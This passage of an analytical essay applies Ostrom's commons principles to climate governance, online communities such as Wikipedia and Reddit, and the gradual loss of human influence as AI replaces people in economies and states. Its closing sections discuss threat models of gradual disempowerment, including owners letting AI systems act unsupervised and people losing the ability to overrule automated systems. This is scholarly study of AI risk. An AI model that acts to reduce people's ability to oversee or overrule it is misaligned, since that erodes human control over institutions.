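Ostrom's main American example had less higher-level authority over it. Under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, ten north-eastern states capped emissions from their power plants and auctioned the permits. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, found that coal generation fell in the participating states while gas generation rose in neighbouring ones. They estimated that this increase offset about half of the reduction. States can also leave. New Jersey dropped out after 2011 and came back in 2020, Virginia left at the end of 2023, and in 2025 Pennsylvania gave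 up its attempt to join. The collective-risk models that favoured local institutions assumed that members could not leave.

### The gap in 2026

The Paris Agreement of 2015 resembles Ostrom's proposal more than Kyoto did. Each country writes its own pledge, common reporting rules let countries compare their efforts, and nobody punishes a country that falls short. Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) measures how far the pledges fall short, and it published its latest estimate in October 2026.

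According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), global emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting all greenhouse gases by their warming effect. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as UNEP now thinks possible would take these cuts from the 2025 level:

| Year | Cut needed | Cut if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18 per cent | 5 to 8 per cent |
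| 2035 | 45 per cent | 11 to 15 per cent |
| 2040 | 69 per cent | |

In 2035 the difference is between 17.5 and 20 billion tonnes a year, about a third of what the world emits now. UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and 2.8°C under current policies. The previous year's report put warming under the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

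UNEP attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026, and to revised estimates of past emissions. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reported that this was 70 per cent of the increase among countries whose emissions grew. It was also about as much as the European trading system, the most successful regional scheme, is estimated to have saved in an average year over nine years.

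The withdrawal accounts for only a small part of the gap, though, and most of it exists because the countries still in the agreement have promised too little. The American increase in 2025 was less than 1 per cent of the shortfall expected in 2035, and UNEP had estimated that leaving the agreement would add about 0.1°C.

### What American states did

When President Trump first announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, several governors founded the U.S. Climate Alliance, whose members promised to pursue the agreement's goals in their own states. The country left in 2020 and returned in 2021. After Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, the alliance told the United Nations that its 24 members would carry on. By its own estimate, they make up more than half of the country's population and economy. In September 2025, California extended its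 cap on emissions to 2045.

Subnational governments kept paying for a global benefit after the federal government had stopped, the kind of behaviour that Ostrom expected and that Olson's theory makes hard to explain. But the governors could not take the United States' place in the agreement, because only countries and the European Union can be parties to it. UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with projections from current policies. Mostly because of this change, the global gap between pledges and policies seemed to shrink, although governments had made little real progress in closing it.

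The federal government also worked against the states. In April 2025 the president told the attorney general to challenge state climate laws. In May the Department of Energy ordered a coal plant in Michigan, an alliance state, to stay open, days before its owner planned to close it. In June the president signed resolutions cancelling California's permission to set stricter vehicle rules. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) lists similar orders to other coal plants, the end of tax credits for wind and solar power, and the reversal of the government's finding that greenhouse gases endanger health.

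UNEP blamed the rise in American emissions on growing demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power. Emissions might have risen further without the states' policies, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

### Power in polycentric systems

Tiffany Morrison, Neil Adger and colleagues (2019) had made a general version of this point in *The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance*. They argued that many polycentric systems were struggling to keep up with environmental change, and that scholars had paid too little attention to power in these systems. They described three types of power. *Power by design* is the authority that laws and constitutions assign. *Pragmatic power* belongs to the people who carry out rules and interpret them in practice. *Framing power* is the ability to define what the problem is and whose problem it is.

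All three kinds of power appear in the climate cases. The federal orders to coal plants are power by design. The consultants who approved projects after a few hours' work had pragmatic power, regardless of the mechanism's rules. Ostrom gave an example of framing when she wrote that people had so often presented climate change as a global issue that local politicians could not see what their own cities might do.

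Dietz, Ostrom and colleagues wrote in 2003 that differences in power let some users ignore the rules of a commons or rewrite them in their own interest. They also warned that when governments hand out tradable permits, existing polluters have too much influence over who gets them. But Ostrom's climate papers mostly present larger units as helpers. In the 2010 article, she writes that once larger units get involved, a polycentric system can deal with "local tyrants" and people who do not contribute. She writes much less there about what happens when the larger units are the ones obstructing.

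Berkeley's loan programme had already run into this problem. In 2010 the federal agency that regulates the mortgage market objected that the city's claim on a house would be paid before the mortgage lender's, and most similar American programmes for homeowners stopped. The regulator's concern about lenders was reasonable, but the episode shows that a local experiment's success may count for little against a decision made one or two levels of government higher.

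The approach's critics and defenders overlap. Dave Huitema, one of Morrison's co-authors, had also edited *Governing Climate Change: Polycentricity in Action?* (2018) with Andrew Jordan and others. The book tested five claims, about local action, mutual adjustment, experiments, trust and overarching rules. The last offers the best reply to the criticism. On this view, polycentric systems were always meant to have common rules that limit what their strongest members can do, as Vincent Ostrom had said in 1972. This defends the theory but does not solve the practical problem, because no world body can impose such rules on a large country. That was why Elinor Ostrom proposed acting without a treaty.

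In *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, McGinnis (2016), a member of Ostrom's school, defined polycentric governance in three steps, by its structure, its process and its outcome. Climate policy clearly has the structure, with thousands of governments and firms making their own decisions. It has some of the process, since cities and states copy and consult one another. It is still unclear whether it produces the outcome, and the number of participants cannot settle that question.

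Later work has not settled the matter. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* claims at least six advantages for polycentric systems, including competition and cooperation between decision makers. It compares these systems with national governments that try to direct climate policy from the centre. This comparison is fair for deciding how a willing country should organize its policy, but it does not address the problem of unwilling countries.

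### Cheaper panels and missing limits

The strongest case for having many centres of governance comes from technology. Since the Paris Agreement, according to Scripps News, the world's renewable capacity has grown three times faster than expected and its solar capacity seven times faster. Germany paid generously for solar power from 2000, when it was still expensive, and Chinese manufacturers later greatly expanded production. The price of solar panels fell by around 90 per cent during the 2010s. No treaty required any of this, and countries that had contributed nothing could buy the cheaper panels. Ostrom's argument about experiments holds up well here, although large national governments, rather than towns or neighbourhoods, ran the most important ones.

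Cheaper panels lower *C*, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy everywhere. The project that would have cost the city $10 million and brought $6 million in local benefits becomes worthwhile if its price falls below $6 million. With each such fall, people will make some cuts for their own benefit that would previously have required an enforceable agreement.

Fossil fuel emissions nevertheless continued to rise in 2025, as Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) noted, because countries were adding clean energy without retiring enough fossil fuel capacity. Closing a working coal plant imposes a loss on its owner and workers, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Most of the cuts that remain after the cheap ones are like this. Governments that have forced such cuts, as in Europe, had the legal authority to do so. Cities and states without that authority have mostly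 been able only to add to a limit set by someone else, and no one has set a global limit.

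## Self-government in very large online communities

Online communities let researchers compare many attempts at self-government, which is impossible for a single global commons such as the atmosphere. Volunteers have founded hundreds of thousands of these communities, often on identical software that records each member's actions, and a few have grown to millions of users.

### What can run out online

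Copying an encyclopedia article does not use it up, so the main danger is that too few people contribute. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) adjusts Ostrom's second principle for this reason. People who run a digital commons have to watch for under-use, rather than overuse as villagers did, and give contributors a reason to continue.

Some online resources can run out. Servers for Minecraft, a video game whose players build a world together, need about a gigabyte of memory for each extra player, so a crowd can slow the game for everyone. Volunteers' attention is also limited. A vandal can deface an article in seconds, and the editor who repairs it has less time for writing. The articles are a public good, but the editors' time is closer to a common-pool resource.

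A reader who spends a minute correcting a date gets the whole corrected article, however many others read it. The size of Wikipedia, a volunteer-written encyclopedia with more than 60 million articles in over 300 languages, suggests that such cases matter a great deal when each contribution takes little effort, though Olson dismissed them as trivial. But a volunteer who checks a stranger's footnotes or settles other people's quarrels does the work and gains little personally, so is again tempted to leave it to others.

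### Five thousand game servers

Anyone can run a Minecraft server on a rented computer and invite strangers to play. Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, used these servers to study how rules develop as communities grow. Between November 2014 and November 2016 they contacted 370,000 servers several times a day. They dropped about 220,000 that were disconnected, 70,000 that lasted less than a month and 75,000 that did not report their rules in full. After they also excluded large commercial servers, 5,216 remained.

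The study measured success by the size of a server's core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. Only 35 per cent of administrators recruited a core group that included anyone besides themselves, and fewer than 5 per cent built one of more than four people. Half of the servers lasted eight weeks or less.

Administrators set rules by installing small programs called plugins from a public catalogue. One plugin gives players private storage that others cannot steal from, and another keeps a public record of what happens to every object. Frey and Sumner counted the plugins that dealt with a shared problem and compared them with the maximum number of players each administrator allowed at once.

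| Measure | On servers planned for more players | Link with the core group as servers get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | Higher | Positive |
| Problems covered (bad behaviour, computer capacity, resources in the game) | Higher, but weak once the other measures are included | Positive alone, none once the others are included |
| Kinds of rule (communication, information, trade, administrator's powers) | Higher alone, lower once the others are included | Unclear alone, negative once the others are included |
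| How unusual the rules are | No difference | None |

Larger successful servers had more kinds of rules, but mainly because they had more rules overall. Among servers with the same number of rules, those planned for more players tended to have fewer kinds. Rules about the computer's capacity were most clearly linked with success on large servers.

The study shows that regulation grows with size, but it is not evidence of collective choice, because a single administrator makes the decisions on each server. Larger servers also had more rules that strengthened the administrator. Frey and Sumner suggested that communities benefit from a strong leader, since players who dislike one can easily move to another server and keep their identity and friends. But their figures show no link between these rules and the size of the core group, and support only the narrower point that administrators who plan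 for more players give themselves more power. The argument about leaving also would not apply to Valencian farmers, who could not move their fields to a better-run canal.

Frey and Sumner interpreted their results as evidence that better regulation helps large servers succeed, though they acknowledged that a large core group might instead lead an administrator to add rules. Small servers also probably have a higher share of real-life friends, who may need fewer rules. The largest server in the sample allowed 284 players at once, so the findings can't be extended to communities of millions.

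In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) drew attention to what they called the constitutional layer, the rules about who may change the rules. They criticized designers who assume that one person will make these decisions. Suggestion boxes and non-binding polls can make members more willing to obey without giving them any power. They thought a single decision-maker might suit a small, new community, but would eventually be unable to gather enough information or make decisions that members accept as legitimate as the community grew.

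### Wikipedia, principle by principle

Wikipedia's editors write most of their own rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, runs the servers, while volunteers decide what the articles contain and what to do about people who break the rules. About 40,000 people edit the English edition at least five times a month, and roughly 800 administrators can delete pages and block users.

| Principle | English Wikipedia |
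|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Weak: anyone may edit most pages, though some disputed ones require an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly: each language edition adapts its rules, but readers owe nothing for what they use |
| Collective choice | Editors propose and change policies in open discussions |
| Monitoring | Every page has a public history, and editors can follow the pages they care about |
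| Graduated sanctions | Warnings usually come first, then short blocks, then longer or indefinite ones |
| Conflict resolution | Editors discuss a dispute, ask others to comment, or take serious misconduct to a committee that they elect |
| Right to organize | The Foundation leaves most decisions to editors but can overrule them |
| Nested enterprises | Topic groups work within editions, and more than 300 editions share a few basic principles |

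Monitoring works much like turn-taking on a canal. An editor who has spent weeks on an article has a personal reason to notice damage to it, and a list of recent changes shows her the damage. She can restore the old version in a couple of clicks, which takes less effort than the vandal's edit did, whether the encyclopedia has a thousand articles or millions.

For *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance*, Forte, Larco and Bruckman (2009) interviewed 20 people who had held various responsibilities on the English edition. They concluded that governance was becoming more decentralized as the community grew, as theories of offline commons had predicted. Their main example of local government was WikiProject Military History, one of the oldest and most productive groups of editors working on a single subject. Forte and Bruckman (2008), in *Scaling Consensus*, had already reported this trend in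 both content decisions and the regulation of behaviour, based on 11 interviews. The interviews are good evidence of how the system works for the people who run it, but not of how it looks to people who tried to join and gave up.

Editors also created formal procedures that the software did not require. To earn "featured" status, an article goes through open review against written criteria, and a few experienced editors judge whether the reviewers agree. Such procedures let strangers cooperate, but newcomers have to learn them.

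The norms that came to dominate Wikipedia date mostly from its early years, when far fewer people took part. Later members have the right to change them but have mostly built around them. Morgan (2013) wrote in *Coordinating the Commons* that the core community of editors had been shrinking since 2007, partly because the social climate had become less welcoming. Other volunteer projects have also grown and then declined, often as they became less open. Experienced editors save time by quickly undoing bad edits, but this may drive away beginners who made honest mistakes and would have become regular editors.

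In 2019, the Wikimedia Foundation banned an English Wikipedia administrator for a year without going through the editors' elected committee. About twenty other administrators gave up their powers in protest. The Foundation then let the committee review the case, and the committee lifted the ban but did not make him an administrator again.

### Early members keep control

Wikipedia is one successful case, and researchers may have picked it because it succeeded. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) used hundreds of other wikis, websites that their readers can edit, to test the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". This law holds that as a membership organization grows, a few leaders take control and come to serve their own interests.

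They began with 76,473 wikis on Wikia, a commercial host, and kept the 1 per cent with the most contributors. After removing some with corrupted data, they had 683, on subjects from video games to the city of Seattle. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators. Making someone an administrator uses up no resources, and the software sets no limit on the number, so scarcity does not explain why a wiki would appoint only a few.

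For each week of each wiki's existence, Shaw and Hill recorded whether it had added an administrator, who had edited the policy pages, and how often administrators had undone the work of experienced contributors. They counted contributors as experienced if they had at least five edits that others had left in place and no more than a quarter of their edits undone. This excluded most vandals.

All three measures moved toward oligarchy, as Michels would have predicted. In otherwise similar weeks, the odds of adding an administrator were about 62 per cent as high for a wiki with ten times as many accounts. As wikis grew, administrators did more of the work on policy pages and undid more edits by experienced members. Seattle Wiki added no administrators between late 2005 and April 2010, although its membership kept growing.

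The 62 per cent figure depends on holding activity constant, and real growth usually brings more activity. In Shaw and Hill's model, doubling the number of edits in a week roughly doubles the odds of adding an administrator. If a wiki's accounts, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all grew tenfold, the odds would be about 1.4 times as high by their estimates. New administrators would still arrive far more slowly than new members, so the same small group would govern many more people. The changes in the other two measures were small, only fractions of an edit a week for a typical wiki.

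Shaw and Hill also noted that some of the wikis seemed much more democratic than others, and they could not say why. Their result does not contradict the interviews on Wikipedia outright, because a community can open more places for making decisions while the same people take part in most of them.

### How a few administrators captured an encyclopedia

The worst known failure of Wikipedia's self-government happened in one of its smaller editions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares the Croatian and Serbian editions, which are similar in age and language. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia, filled it with far-right bias, and blocked and banned editors who objected. For several years, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp where Croatia's wartime fascist regime murdered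 its prisoners, called it a "collection and labor camp".

Few people could stop them. The table gives monthly averages since 2016 for the four editions in closely related languages. Device counts only roughly measure the number of readers.

| Edition | Active editors | Devices used to read it | Devices per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | About 13,000 |
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million | About 22,000 |
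| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | About 23,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | About 50,000 |

The number of editors alone does not explain the capture, since the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had fewer editors and were not captured. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian communities and people with roles across Wikipedia. They proposed that Croatian Wikipedia was open to capture because of a combination of factors: it was a valuable target, it had admitted few people to positions of authority in its early years, and its members preferred personal, informal arrangements to formal ones. This explanation fits the two communities they compared, but two cases are too few to establish it.

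Kharazian and colleagues described Wikipedia as polycentric, with a very thin central layer. Each edition writes and enforces its own policies and chooses its own leaders, as Ostrom's principles recommend. The Croatian administrators used that independence to shut out their critics. By 2020, largely through volunteers' efforts, many of these administrators had lost their powers, and the worst offenders were banned. The Foundation's own assessment came a year later. Ostrom had expected larger units to help deal with local tyrants, and the wider community did, but only after about nine years.

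### Reddit's moderators and the company above them

Reddit also has layers, but a company owns the top one. The site hosts more than 100,000 active discussion groups, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. The software lets moderators remove those who joined a group's team after them, but not those who joined before. Members do not normally elect moderators.

In 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge outside programs for access to its site. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year. Many moderators relied on such apps. On 12 June, moderators closed more than 8,000 groups to the public in protest, many for two days. Reddit warned moderators who kept their groups closed longer that it could replace them, and most groups reopened. Apollo shut down at the end of the month. Reddit kept the charges but exempted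 some moderation tools and non-commercial apps for people with disabilities.

The moderators had overcome the collective action problem Olson described. Thousands of groups acted together within weeks, helped by having a common opponent, as were the fishers and forest users who formed federations against outsiders. But the moderators had no secure right to organize. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, compared them to a "landed gentry" and suggested that members should be able to vote them out. He had a point, since members had not elected the moderators, but members could not vote him out either. In September 2024 the company began requiring moderators to ask permission before making a public group private, which took away the means of protest they had used.

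In *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, the platform's provider is central to monitoring and sanctions because both depend on features of its software. By changing the software, a provider could remove users' ability to do either, whereas a village headman could forbid a meeting but not make it impossible. The blog post *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* concludes that applying most of Ostrom's principles directly to online communities is probably not enough, and that the principles need to explicitly address the unequal power built into such software.

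Wikipedia's editors are in a stronger position because they could leave and continue the encyclopedia elsewhere. Its licence lets anyone copy the articles, and the software is free. Some Spanish-language editors left in 2002 and started a separate encyclopedia because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Moving a large community is still hard, but the possibility that editors will leave gives the Foundation a reason to listen that Reddit's owners do not have.

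### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Chatbots let people use up editors' time with much less work. Suppose ten volunteers each spend an hour a day checking new articles, and each check takes 15 minutes. Together they can check 40 articles a day. If a new article takes two hours to write, it takes 80 hours of work to fill the volunteers' day. If a chatbot writes one in a minute, one person can fill it in 40 minutes. Vandalism was easy to undo because the damage was obvious, but editors have to check a fluent article with invented sources line by line.

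In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that its author had pasted in a chatbot's output without checking it, such as sentences addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that do not exist. In November, they adopted a guideline against using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write articles from scratch.

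In March 2026 they went further and prohibited using such models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use one to suggest minor corrections to their own writing or to help with translation, as long as they check the result. Under the new rule, an editor's style alone does not justify a sanction, because some people write like a chatbot.

The vote on the March rule was 40 to 2, according to news reports. The voters were about one in a thousand of the people who edit the English edition at least five times a month, and a tiny share of its readers. Wikipedia's editors treat such a vote as a sign of agreement rather than a ballot, and others can reopen the question. Most editors never take part in these decisions, so the rule depends on them accepting what a few dozen people have worked out. Wikipedia still meets Ostrom's standard, which requires only that most of those affected by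 a rule be able to take part in changing it.

Editors also resisted AI introduced by the Wikimedia Foundation. In June 2025 the Foundation began a trial that would have placed AI-written summaries at the top of some articles. Editors objected strongly, fearing that errors would damage Wikipedia's reputation, and the Foundation paused the trial. Unlike in the Reddit dispute, the organization that owned the servers backed down.

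These rules govern what people add to the encyclopedia. They cannot stop AI firms from taking from it.

### What AI firms take from Wikipedia

AI firms use Wikipedia to train their models and to answer questions. Its licence permits this, even for profit, provided that reusers credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Copying leaves the articles intact, but it costs the Wikimedia Foundation money. In April 2025 the Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. These programs accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the servers do not keep ready.

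The larger risk is that people stop visiting. In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent over several months, compared with the same months in 2024. It attributed the fall to chatbots and AI summaries in search results, and to younger people's preference for video and social media. The Foundation made the estimate after improving how it distinguishes people from bots, but the figure does not show how much each cause contributed. Readers who get Wikipedia's facts elsewhere do not see the edit button or the appeal for donations. AI firms could therefore reduce the supply of new editors, even though their use of the articles does not deplete them.

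The Foundation has little power to exclude them, but it can sell them faster and more reliable access to the same articles through its paid product, Wikimedia Enterprise. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. In Ostrom's terms, the articles remain a public good while fast delivery becomes a toll good. Others propose that communities own AI systems themselves, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes.

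These payments move Wikipedia closer to Ostrom's principle that benefits should match contributions, but Wikipedia needs volunteer editors more than money. The Foundation can spend the fees on servers and staff, but it does not pay volunteers to write. It is too early to say whether the drop in visits has reduced the number of editors. That number began to fall in 2007, long before chatbots, so a further decline would be hard to attribute to AI.

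## Whether loss of influence to AI is a commons problem

Wikipedia's editors have some influence over the Wikimedia Foundation because it cannot produce the encyclopedia without them. If chatbots could write and check the articles reliably, the Foundation could still ask volunteers for their opinions, but it would lose little by ignoring them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to keep them running, and that AI could remove this need. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over these systems as AI replaces people in them step by step.

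### Why institutions have served people

People sometimes steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they more often do it without trying, because institutions depend on their labour and judgement. Payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms therefore mostly pay people to make things that other people want. If AI does most of the work, wages will shrink, and firms will have less reason to make what former workers need.

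Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, which Ostrom also used, to show that even routine administration relies on willing compliance. Soldiers and clerks can refuse orders that an automated police force might carry out. Harmful ideologies also needed living followers, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out.

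People can lose influence to AI without any AI system rebelling. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a faster rival, and governments also fear falling behind one another. Young people have less reason to learn a skill that machines may soon have. A remedy in one area can also reduce people's influence in another. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend more on the government while it depends less on them.

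Each act of delegation to AI may be sensible by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a tax office can regain control from its software only if the law lets it overrule the software and its staff still know how to assess a tax return.

### Support and criticism

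Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need their citizens' taxes less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have spent heavily on citizens while giving them little say, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people live well but lose control.

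Norway weakens the comparison. It earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil in 1969. If so, citizens may keep their influence if their countries protect it before AI replaces much of their work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepted the conclusion but doubted that taxes were so important. He thought ordinary people's influence rested more on their ability to rebel or stop working. He also disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who, as Mowshowitz understood him, assumed that people would own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz expected many owners to let their systems act on their own, because those who did not would lose to those who did. Even if Cowen's assumption were correct, the owners would keep their influence but most people could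 still lose theirs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence slipping can organize, and the resulting conflict may slow or reverse the change. Their expectations also affect the outcome, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička borrowed the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

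Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether institutions might restrain one another, and replied that institutions' influence on one another can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years, when workers can still strike and governments still need them. It is weaker later, because in the scenario opponents gradually lose their means of opposition.

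There is little direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning that users were forming false beliefs, making value judgements that were not their own, or acting against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Following the chatbot's advice did not by itself count as disempowerment. Because the study covers individuals, it cannot show whether a ministry or a company is becoming harder for people to influence.

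### What the shared resource would be

Ostrom's principles apply to resources that a group shares and can ruin. These need not be natural, since Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* counts mainframe computers among common-pool resources. AI might erode four things that could qualify.

| Candidate | Does use by some leave less for others? | Is it hard to exclude people? | Are its boundaries clear? |
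|---|---|---|---|
| Human influence over institutions | Yes, if each replacement of people weakens everyone's hold | Yes, because a responsive government also serves those who did nothing to keep it so | Fairly, within one state or organization |
| Bargaining power of labour | Partly, but it can also vanish without any overuse | Yes, because higher pay often reaches workers outside the union | Yes, for one trade or workplace |
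| Jointly produced data and knowledge | No for copying, yes for upkeep | Partly, because owners can restrict access until someone copies the data | Yes for a dataset, no for the open web |
| Public deliberation | No, it weakens through disuse, though attention can run out | Yes for the benefits of good decisions, no for a single forum | Yes for a forum, no for public debate as a whole |

Data and knowledge are the easiest of the four to govern as a commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that the resource that can run out is the labour and money needed to document, correct and host a dataset. People can also found a cooperative around one dataset and decide who belongs. Yet this protects their wider influence only if AI firms need the data. If a thousand people each supply a thousandth of a collection, losing one person's share will hardly affect a firm. All thousand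 can withhold the collection together, but by then the firm may have copied it or found something similar.

Labour's bargaining power matters more, but workers cannot preserve it by restraint alone. Suppose a strike by 100 workers costs their employer 100 a day. If machines can do nine-tenths of the work, the same strike costs 10, even if all 100 workers stay out. A pasture recovers when herders graze fewer animals, but the workers lose bargaining power because of a substitute from outside their group. They are more like the members of Olson's price cartel, which fails when an outsider offers the same product.

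Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes public deliberation as a public good that wastes away when people stop using it, whereas a pasture is damaged by overuse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a similar process for human skills. It assumes that learning requires both practice and some existing ability, and that people forget what they do not practise. In the model, skills hold up until AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's own scale, and then collapse. Recovery from near zero is extremely slow because so little ability is left to build on. The threshold comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of any existing system. If the mechanism is right, though, deliberation, like Wikipedia, has less need for rules that limit use than for rules that make people contribute.

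The best candidate for the shared resource is people's influence over institutions, because people stand to lose it and many separate decisions can use it up. In a hypothetical country of 1,000 firms, each firm that replaces its staff with AI saves 5 but weakens the public's hold on the government by an amount worth 20 to the whole country. Even if the firms shared the entire loss equally, each would lose only 0.02 through its own decision, so it would go ahead. If all of them did so, they would save 5,000 and lose 20,000, leaving them all worse off, like the herders who overgraze Hardin's pasture.

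Loss of influence is still an imperfect fit for the commons model. As Cole and McGinnis stress, Ostrom insisted on separating a resource from the institutions that manage it, and influence over institutions mixes the two. More precisely, the resource being depleted is a government's dependence on its citizens. That dependence has no natural unit, unlike fish, which can be measured in tonnes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves open how to score it. The damage is also likely to be uneven, because replacing the last few people who can overrule the system may change far more than replacing the first thousand clerks.

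### The eight principles applied to influence

| Principle | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People agree which decisions AI may take over and who may hand them over | Suppliers abroad can offer the same services |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits differ between, say, a court and a warehouse, and those who save money pay for the loss they cause | Firms keep the savings while the loss spreads over everyone |
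| Collective choice | Those affected can take part in changing the rules on delegation | Managers and officials usually decide |
| Monitoring | Auditors who answer to the public track how far institutions still rely on people | Nobody has an agreed measure, and firms hold most of the data |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties rise when an organization repeatedly breaks the rules | Strikes and other pressure from below weaken as AI replaces workers |
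| Conflict resolution | People can challenge an automated decision quickly and cheaply | The staff able to judge the complaint may have gone |
| Right to organize | Governments let workers, towns and professions set their own limits | Competition law can restrict agreements between firms |
| Nested enterprises | Workplaces, regions and states each handle the effects within their reach | Rivalry between states pushes each of them to delegate more |

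Some of these difficulties are practical, such as the lack of a measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. The difficulties with sanctions and proportional benefits are deeper, because they depend on whether the public has power over the organizations that delegate to AI.

### A few developers and billions of people

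The leading AI developers look at first like one of Ostrom's groups. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* notes that only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters needed to train the most advanced models. They are a small group in Olson's sense, so they could in principle inspect one another, notice a breach and punish it.

But Stern's point about global commons applies to them, because those who cause the harm are mostly not those who bear it. Suppose six developers each give up 10 under a joint limit on automation, which prevents 600 of harm to the world. If 1 per cent of that harm would have fallen on the developers, they give up 60 to save themselves 6. They could organize and enforce such a limit, but they would not want to. By contrast, if a serious accident would cost the six firms 100 in total, a joint safety rule that costs them 60 and prevents it would be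 worth having. Self-government among developers is therefore more plausible for preventing accidents than for preventing gradual disempowerment, which may happen while their sales rise.

Harré treats Ostrom's principles as ways to reduce destructive competition within a group, so that behaviour that helps the group can spread. This matters for firms that would like to be more careful but fear losing customers to less careful ones. It also means that the principles help whichever group adopts them, so a well-organized group of developers could use them to protect its own profits, as the holders of Indonesia's timber concessions did under Suharto.

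Companies, government offices and households make most of the decisions to replace people with AI, not the developers. Developers who publish their models for anyone to run also lose most of their control over how others use them. An agreement among six developers would therefore leave much of the process unchanged.

The people affected have the stronger reason to act, but they number billions and mostly have no say in what their employer or government delegates to AI. Many also contribute a little to the problem when they choose a cheaper automated service, as households do in Stern's account of climate change. Stern's revised principle would give everyone affected a say, but it includes no method for obtaining one from organizations that have no need to give it.

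### When nobody needs your labour

The villagers Ostrom studied could punish one another because they had something to withhold. The Philippine irrigation societies depended on their members' combined labour, even though they could easily replace any one farmer. AI could make human labour as a whole replaceable, and people would then lose the threat of withholding it, which lay behind most of the sanctions.

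Irrigation in Nepal offers a close parallel. Farmers near the intake of a canal can take water first and leave little for those at the far end. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, explain that these farmers often share the water because they need the others' help to rebuild the intakes, which are simple structures of stone and brushwood that the river regularly damages.

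Suppose the canal brings water worth 100 when everyone works, but only 50 when the farmers near the intake repair it alone. Those farmers will accept any division that leaves them more than 50, so the farmers at the far end can bargain for nearly half. If a government then builds a concrete intake that needs no yearly repair, the canal brings 100 whoever works. The canal is better, but the far-end farmers lose their bargaining position because the others no longer need their labor. Ostrom and Gardner's evidence fits this reasoning, since water was divided less equally where canals had permanent intakes.

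AI could make workers and taxpayers dispensable, just as the concrete made those farmers dispensable. This is the hardest objection to treating disempowerment as a commons problem, because people who are no longer needed have less power to impose the sanctions that most of the other principles rely on. Even if they wrote fair rules and detected every breach, a firm or government that needed nothing from them could ignore the rules.

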